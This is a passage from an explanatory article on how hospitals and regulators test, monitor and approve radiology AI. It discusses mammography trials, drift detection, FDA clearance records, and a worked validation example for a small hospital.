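*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a silent trial in London. The team installed Google's mammography model at 12 screening sites and analyzed 9,266 cases. They had set the model's threshold using data from 2016. In 2023 the model would have recalled 11.3% of women for more tests at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team raised the threshold, and the model's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%.

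The model's AUC was 0.98 in both the old data and the new, so a study that reported only AUC would have missed the problem. The trial also showed that the national screening software could not record the model's results automatically.

A silent trial can't measure how the software affects radiologists, because they never see its output. Langlotz told Imaging Technology News in July 2026 that "detection and triage algorithms can slow radiology down," because radiologists have to track down every detection and work out which are real (*Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*). In one study covered by the *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, falsely flagged head scans took a median of 1 minute 14 seconds longer to read. At that rate, the imagined detector's 57 false alarms would add about 70 minutes of reading time over 2,000 scans. The extra time may be worthwhile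 if the correct flags get bleeding patients treated sooner, but a hospital has to time both effects to know.

### What a randomized trial adds

The best evidence on how AI changes radiologists' work comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas.

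| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They were the trial's main outcome because a cancer that turns up soon after a clear mammogram may be one that screening missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference was not statistically significant. The trial's formal aim was to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) overstates the result by reporting the 12% as an established reduction.

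The same article reports that screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have come to light within two years if screening had missed them. The gain in sensitivity may save lives by finding these cancers early, but some may have been too slow-growing to matter. The trial's lead author, Kristina Lång, said that later screening rounds would help show the long-term benefits and risks.

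An earlier analysis of the trial found that AI cut the number of readings by 44%. Researchers could have estimated that reduction from stored images, but not how radiologists would respond to the software's marks.

Despite the trial's size, its results may not apply to other hospitals. It used four sites in one country, one type of mammography machine and one AI system, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity. American hospitals mostly use one reader per mammogram, so they would be comparing AI with a different standard. A Korean study of single reading found 13.8% more cancers with AI, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The review pooled that study with the Swedish trial and another from Sweden, but advised against using the pooled result because the three addressed different questions.

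The software has also changed since the trial, which used version 1.7 of Transpara and assigned two readers to any mammogram with the top score of 10. In Norwegian data, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that version 1.7 gave that score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. The newer version looks better, but it would send a different set of women to two readers, which the trial did not test.

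### Should local tests replace external ones?

Youssef and colleagues, some of them also at Stanford, go further than Langlotz and his co-authors. They argue that hospitals should stop treating external validation as the main test of a model and should validate the model locally before every installation and regularly afterward. Researchers usually pick external datasets for their availability, and a few such datasets can't represent every hospital that might buy the product. Patients and equipment also change, so even a sound result goes out of date.

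Their main example is a sepsis prediction model sold by the medical records company Epic. Epic reported AUCs of 0.73 to 0.83 from three health systems, but later studies elsewhere found 0.60 to 0.64. Epic has since said it will fit the new version to each site's patients.

The comparison is weaker because the sepsis model is not an imaging model. The argument is strongest for models that use what the group calls "operational inputs," or data about how a hospital delivers care, because there is no reason to expect those data to match elsewhere. A bleed looks much the same on a scan in Palo Alto as on one in Mumbai. Images do carry signs of local practice, such as chest tubes and the use of portable scanners, so the difference between the two kinds of model is one of degree. The group also cites the review by Yu and colleagues as showing that almost all models perform worse on outside data,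 but the performance of nearly half the algorithms in that review changed little.

The framework also requires local validation, so the dispute is over whether external tests are worth doing as well. They seem to be, because a shared reference test lets a hospital reject a weak product before spending months on a silent trial. The test can also include more rare bleeds and more patients from small groups than one hospital sees in years. If every hospital also adjusts its own copy of the model, as Youssef and colleagues suggest, each version will have only local evidence to support it. But they are right that an external result isn't enough to approve a model for a particular hospital, and both sides would have the hospital run its own test before relying on the software.

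### Monitoring a model in use

After installation, a hospital can monitor the images going into a model, the results coming out, and how those results compare with later diagnoses.

Checking the images requires no diagnoses. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, trained a second network to tell older images from recent ones. If the network does better than chance on images left out of its training, the two sets differ in some way. In simulations with 130,486 retinal photographs, the method needed about 150 images from each period to detect a batch of unusually poor quality. It needed 30,000 training images to reach a 79% detection rate for a change in the proportion of men and women. A clinic that took 1,000 images a month would need two and a half years to collect that many.

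Monitoring the output can be as simple as counting flags. The hemorrhage detector flagged 142 of 2,000 scans in its silent trial, or about 7%. If that rate rises to 10%, a scanner might be faulty, or the hospital might be treating more injured patients. With only 500 scans a week, chance alone would usually move the count between about 24 and 46. In the London trial, Kelly and colleagues saw so much weekly variation that they warned drift would be hard to detect.

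Comparing an AI's results with later diagnoses is the only direct check on its accuracy. Radiology Partners, an American practice, uses language models to extract findings from radiologists' reports and compares them with the AI's output, according to Radiology Business' *How Radiology Partners is using large language models to monitor AI deployment*. But once a detector is in use, radiologists see its flags before they write their reports, so the reports are no longer independent of the AI. Checking only the flagged scans is easier, but it measures false alarms and not misses. *Clinical Impact of an AI Decision Support System*, for example, compared a hemorrhage product's flags with the final reports but did not re-examine the 2,018 scans the product had passed as clear. Some diagnoses, such as those of interval cancers, also take years.

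Hospitals are therefore tempted to rely on the first two methods, which are quick. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested whether an alarm from them means that a model has got worse. They used two public chest X-ray networks, which convert each image into a list of 1,024 numbers, *h*, and calculate their disease scores, *z*, from it:

*z* = *Wh* + *b*

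*W* and *b* are fixed after training, so a change δ to the list leaves every score the same if *W*δ = 0. The team made six such changes. A monitor that tracked a compressed version of *h* raised an alarm for all six, although no patient's result had changed, while a monitor that tracked the scores raised none. When the team altered the images themselves, for example by blurring or brightening them, the first monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the second in 52%.

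The second monitor's signal, a shift in the average predicted probability, best predicted how much less accurate the probabilities had become, but it predicted losses in AUC poorly. The first monitor's signal was the best predictor of those losses. The alterations were artificial and both networks were weak, with AUCs of 0.733 and 0.714, so these rankings may not hold in a hospital. However, the result for the six harmless changes follows from the algebra, and the team reproduced it with two better networks. The team advises treating an alarm about the images as a reason to check scanners and settings, and withdrawing or recalibrating a model only when its outputs or later diagnoses confirm a problem, or when a rule set in advance requires it.

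### When one model does many tasks

All of this assumes that a model has a known task. But a foundation model might draft the whole report on a head scan, covering bleeds, strokes, tumors, fractures and dozens of other findings. Under the 2020–21 framework, each finding would need its own definition, reference scans and local test.

A model that passes a separate test for each finding might still produce reports that radiologists often have to correct. Suppose a model checks for 50 findings with a specificity of 98% for each. If its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false finding in a healthy patient would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be high.

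*Foundation Models in Radiology* (Paschali, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a review Langlotz co-wrote, discusses how to evaluate foundation models. Written reports are difficult to score because two correct reports can differ in wording, and sometimes there is no reference report to compare with. The review's suggestions include standard benchmarks, ratings by radiologists, ratings by another language model, and experiments in which radiologists look for a model's weaknesses. It also calls for subgroup analysis before clinical use and continual monitoring afterward.

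Two features that the review presents as advantages make staged testing harder. Large models can acquire abilities that nobody trained them for, so users may rely on them for tasks that nobody has defined or tested. The review also supports models that keep learning from new data in real time. A silent trial tests a model as it is during the trial, and a model that keeps learning may soon behave differently. The 2020–21 framework allows planned updates if the company submits a change plan in advance, but a company can't easily write one for abilities it doesn't expect.

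## What regulators and hospitals should require before clinical use

Someone has to write the standards for this testing, run the tests, pay for them and act on the results. In the 2021 brief, Larson and colleagues compared the frameworks proposed by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and an international forum of device regulators, and argued that all three left parts of this work unaddressed.

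### Who should do what

Under their proposal, medical societies would define the diagnostic tasks, and independent evaluators would test products against those definitions. Manufacturers would have to show that a product maintains its performance at each hospital that installs it. Regulators would require evidence at every stage, an approach the three described in their Brookings article as regulating "the entire lifecycle" of an algorithm.

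Some of this already exists. The American College of Radiology (2026), a professional body with more than 40,000 members, told the US health department that it publishes descriptions of useful imaging tasks for developers and runs a registry that monitors AI products in use. However, following the descriptions and joining the registry are both voluntary.

The call for independent evaluators responds to what Larson and colleagues described as "inherent conflicts of interest." A company that tests its own product chooses the hospitals, scans, threshold and comparison group, and it loses sales if the result is poor. It can mislead buyers even with accurate results. For example, a company selling one of the tuberculosis models that Akhtar and colleagues tested could publish only the result from comparing patients with healthy people.

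An independent evaluator could specify the comparison in advance and keep the test images secret, so that companies couldn't tune their products to those images. This works less well if companies choose and pay the evaluator, because an evaluator with a reputation for harsh results would lose business.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Makers do know their own software best, but they don't have each hospital's patients or scanners, and they still have a conflict of interest in testing their own products. A company could pay for the tests and be liable for failures while someone else ran the tests.

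Another objection is that certification is expensive and reveals little about an individual patient. Certification is based on average performance, and a model with 95% sensitivity may be much worse for an elderly patient with an old stroke. Judy Gichoya, an Emory University radiologist, argued at an April 2026 workshop on disability claims that even with full disclosure of a model's testing, an official would not know whether the model worked for a particular claimant. That limitation applies to any diagnostic test, including the maker's own, and is a reason to report results by subgroup and keep a radiologist involved. One shared test also costs less than having every buyer repeat it, although the evaluator would have to rerun it after each major update.

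### Langlotz's position since 2021

Langlotz later put more weight on helping buyers. In a July 2024 Stanford HAI interview, *How Can We Better Regulate Health AI?*, he said the FDA was "doing a fine job under difficult constraints," working with a 50-year-old system from the era of paper records. He was more worried about radiologists, who faced over 600 cleared algorithms from more than 100 companies and struggled to tell which would work in their practices.

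Langlotz wanted companies to disclose more about their training data, and compared this to "Table 1" of a clinical trial paper, which describes the patients. Disclosure would help a children's hospital rule out a model trained only on adults. It wouldn't have shown that Rafferty and Rajan's NIH-trained models would fail at Stanford, so hospitals would still need to test models. Langlotz's statement that "these algorithms don't generalize well to new populations" is too sweeping, since performance changed little on outside data for nearly half the algorithms in the review by Yu and colleagues.

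The interview followed a closed workshop that May, attended by 55 policymakers, scientists, doctors, developers and patient advocates, according to Stanford HAI's *Pathways to Governing AI Technologies in Healthcare*. Langlotz said there was a feeling at the workshop that regulators should focus more on surveillance after a product goes on sale and less on clearance beforehand, and he called this "a healthy dynamic." The 2021 proposal also included monitoring, but as the last step after a long series of tests.

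In his slides for a December 2024 talk to state legislators, *AI in Healthcare* (Langlotz, 2024), Langlotz recommended more transparency, monitoring over time and "'Consumer reports' for health AI." *Consumer Reports* is an American magazine that buys and tests products and publishes the results for subscribers. If Langlotz meant the comparison literally, buyers would fund the testing, which would remove the conflict of interest without a new law.

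Langlotz told Stanford HAI that he saw no clear path to regulatory approval for using large language models to solve clinical problems, because they make up facts and learn from the internet a distorted picture of how common diseases are. He was more hopeful about software that drafts radiology reports, which could save time. In October 2026, he and 15 other Stanford scholars sent policy recommendations on generative AI devices to the FDA. Stanford HAI's *Healthcare AI Policy* lists their response.

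### What FDA clearance shows

Most AI devices reach the American market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway. The maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate, and usually doesn't have to run a clinical trial. A device with no predicate goes through a stricter review.

By April 2026 the FDA had cleared 1,451 AI devices, 1,104 (76%) of them for radiology, according to Flanders's talk *Medical Imaging*, given at the same workshop as Gichoya's. Langlotz's slides gave a count of 950 in December 2024.

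Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the public records of 903 devices listed by August 2024, 97.1% of which had used the 510(k) pathway. The records reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (55.9%) and stated that there was none for 218 (24.1%). For the other 180, the records didn't specify whether there was one. Of the 505 studies, only 41 were prospective without randomization and 12 were randomized, while the records for more than half didn't give the design. Results by sex were available for 28.7% of the studies and by age for 23.2%.

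Companies had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, half of them within about 14 months of the FDA's decision. The study's figures allow a comparison of recall rates:

| | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| Record states there was none | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Record doesn't specify | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 14 | 2.1% |
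| Software with hardware | 239 | 29 | 12.1% |

Devices with a reported study had fewer recalls, but that doesn't show that the studies prevented recalls. Devices that include hardware account for two-thirds of the recalls, and their makers may run clinical studies less often. The public records are also incomplete, and the FDA's reviewers may have seen evidence that buyers can't see.

In a newer, stricter analysis, published in *PLOS Digital Health* in August 2026, a team led by MIT Critical Data searched for registered trials and publications on 1,357 AI devices authorized through December 5, 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, 34 devices had a registered prospective trial, and researchers had tested only three for their effect on outcomes such as deaths, illness or hospital readmissions. Separately, three of the 1,059 radiology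 devices had a registered trial of any kind.

The search covered one American trial registry and one index of publications, so it may have missed studies elsewhere. Patient outcomes are also an unreasonable test for some products. Software that measures heart volume may be perfectly accurate without having any detectable effect on deaths.

The team wants companies to run prospective studies with at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, followed by outcome trials with at least 2,000. Trials of that size might be enough for common outcomes but not for rare ones. In the Swedish mammography trial, the standard group had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so if 2,000 women were split into two equal groups, there would be about two such cancers in each. Even the Swedish trial, which was more than 50 times as large, couldn't establish a reduction in interval cancers.

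The FDA asks for more than equivalence in some respects. Under a 2022 law, a company can submit a plan listing the updates it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those updates without a new application. In nonbinding draft guidance from January 2025, the agency recommended that companies report performance for relevant patient subgroups and describe any plans for monitoring after sale. None of this requires the site-by-site proof that Larson and colleagues want.

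### Do the rules delay useful tools?

Dreyer and Hillis, two physicians at Massachusetts General Hospital, argue in RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* that the FDA is too slow. They object to its 2026 rejection of a petition proposing an alternative pathway for certain radiology AI devices. The petition came from Harrison.ai, a company they know through board service and joint research. They write that Harrison.ai's chest X-ray software can identify 124 findings abroad but has authorization for only five in the United States, and that just one of 26 digital pathology products available in Europe and Britain had FDA authorization.

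These figures show that American doctors have fewer tools, which could mean missed diagnoses, especially where radiologists are scarce. But the figures don't measure how well the tools work. Judging whether patients are losing out would require knowing the accuracy for each of the other 119 findings and how many false alarms they add in total.

Dreyer and Hillis also agree with Langlotz more than their tone suggests. They want review before sale and monitoring afterward, which they compare to how doctors are licensed and then re-evaluated throughout their careers. They disagree with him mostly over how much evidence to require before sale.

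In a discussion paper published on August 18, 2026, the FDA asked how it should assess medical devices that use generative AI, both before and after sale. These devices can accept open-ended questions, perform many subtasks and give different answers to similar prompts, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Testing a representative sample of everything a user might ask may be impractical. The agency is therefore considering a "competency-based approach" loosely modeled on how doctors are assessed, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

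A competency exam is a less reliable guide for imaging models than for doctors. A doctor who passes a hard exam can nearly always do the easy parts of the job, but a model can do well on one hospital's cases and then flag almost everyone at the next, as the NIH-trained ResNet50 did in Boston. A competency test for models would have to cover different hospitals and scanners as well as different diseases. It would also have to repeat the same case, because some AI devices respond differently to identical inputs, which Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) calls unpredictability.

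The FDA is also weighing whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterward, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This would get tools to patients sooner, but it requires effective monitoring, which now often depends on one hospital's initiative. Flanders described a homemade system for tracking a commercial brain hemorrhage detector. The system detected a rapid drop in performance after the product's use expanded to other hospitals. Without it, the drop might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

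More than 500 comments came in with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The consumer technology trade association CTA warned against forcing generative AI into "static, deterministic molds" designed for physical devices, but it wants the FDA to try its existing frameworks first.

The FDA has given some encouragement to software that drafts radiology reports. It granted Breakthrough Device Designation to Aidoc's First Read, which drafts chest X-ray reports (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its own drafting software that November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation gives a company more contact with reviewers and priority review, but it doesn't allow the company to sell the product or mean that the FDA has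 found it accurate.

Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centers develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. These centers have the local patients and scanners that companies lack, but they are judging their own work, so the case for an outside evaluator applies to them too.

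### Who bears the cost

*Beyond the Algorithm*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, argues that regulating a product throughout its life creates barriers to entry and concentrates the market. The argument is incomplete, but its reasoning is sound because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If monitoring costs $2 million a year, a company with 2,000 hospital customers spends $1,000 per hospital, while a start-up with 20 spends $100,000 per hospital.

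The number of cleared devices grew from 950 to 1,451 in under two years, which suggests that existing rules haven't kept companies out. But this is weak evidence about the effect of stricter rules, and a few large firms may account for much of the growth. Shared test sets and registries would better address the concern that stricter rules would keep companies out, because they spread the fixed cost. They might even help a small company with a good product, which could cite an independent result instead of relying on a famous name.

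Regulators can also require less evidence for lower-risk devices. The American Hospital Association wants the FDA to concentrate monitoring on higher-risk devices and to address hospitals' lack of resources, according to 24x7 Magazine's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*. The FDA's discussion paper sorts generative devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports that approach but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay access and discourage investment. Under this approach, software that reads X-rays without a radiologist would need far more evidence than software that suggests wording for a radiologist to edit.

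The American College of Radiology says vendors often charge hospitals per patient or per use, while Medicare usually covers AI through existing payments instead of paying for it separately. It says radiologists also often spend extra time checking the output. The College wants payment tied to demonstrated improvements in quality, efficiency or outcomes. Its members would gain from such payments, but the policy would also give companies a reason to produce evidence that regulatory clearance doesn't require.

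### A working sequence for hospitals

*Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025), a framework for radiology departments, divides the adoption of an AI product into validation, deployment, value assessment and surveillance. A department tests the product on its own stored scans, then tries it in a limited setting before using it everywhere. Throughout, the department tracks the product's value, financial and otherwise. After full deployment, it watches for drift and safety problems.

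Value assessment is the main addition to the tests that Larson and colleagues proposed. An accurate hemorrhage detector may not help, for example if radiologists already read urgent scans within minutes. A trial in one emergency department could measure the time from scan to treatment before and after installation. If that time doesn't fall, the hospital can avoid paying for a wider rollout.

For surveillance, a hospital can join the College's registry, Assess-AI. It records the software version, the inputs and outputs, and whether the AI agreed with the radiologist's report, then compares each site with national figures. This helps locate faults, since a drop in agreement at only one hospital likely has a local cause, such as a new scanner, while a drop everywhere after an update is likely due to the update. But like other monitoring based on reports, the registry can miss mistakes that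 radiologists have copied from the AI.

The College also runs ARCH-AI, a program that recognizes departments for good AI governance, such as keeping a list of the algorithms in use. Departments attest to their own compliance and promise to join the registry if feasible. The College is working toward formal accreditation, which would be a stronger check if it included inspections.

### A hospital without data scientists

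Large academic hospitals can afford to do all of this, but smaller ones often can't. Smaller hospitals may have more to gain from AI, though. Flanders noted that economic studies found it valuable where radiologists were in short supply.

A small hospital can start by asking vendors the three questions that Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, a co-author of the *PLOS Digital Health* analysis, suggested to AuntMinnie. What was the trial's registration number and main outcome? Did its patients resemble ours? Who was excluded? If a vendor can't answer, the hospital has good reason to consider a different one.

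The hospital can then run a small test of its own. If it does 3,000 head scans a year and 3% show bleeding, three months of consecutive scans would include only about 22 bleeds, too few for a useful estimate of sensitivity.

Searching past reports is quicker. Just over a year of records would yield about 100 scans with bleeds, and staff could add 300 chosen at random from those reported as clear. The vendor runs the software on all 400 without seeing the reports. If it finds 90 of the bleeds and wrongly flags 12 of the clear scans, its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 96%. Because the hospital has deliberately included extra bleeds, it has to work out the positive predictive value from its real rate of 3%:

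(0.90 × 0.03) / (0.90 × 0.03 + 0.04 × 0.97) ≈ 41%

About six in ten flags would be false alarms. A radiologist would need to recheck only the 22 scans where the software and the report disagreed, and a spreadsheet is enough for the arithmetic. The test would miss any bleed that both the original radiologist and the software missed, so it is weaker than an independent reading of every scan.

The hospital could ask for a contract that requires the vendor to give notice of every software update and lets the hospital cancel if performance falls. After installation, a radiologist could check a small random sample of scans each month, including some that the software didn't flag. If this is too much work for one hospital, several small hospitals could share it, as long as each contributes scans from its own machines and looks at its own results.
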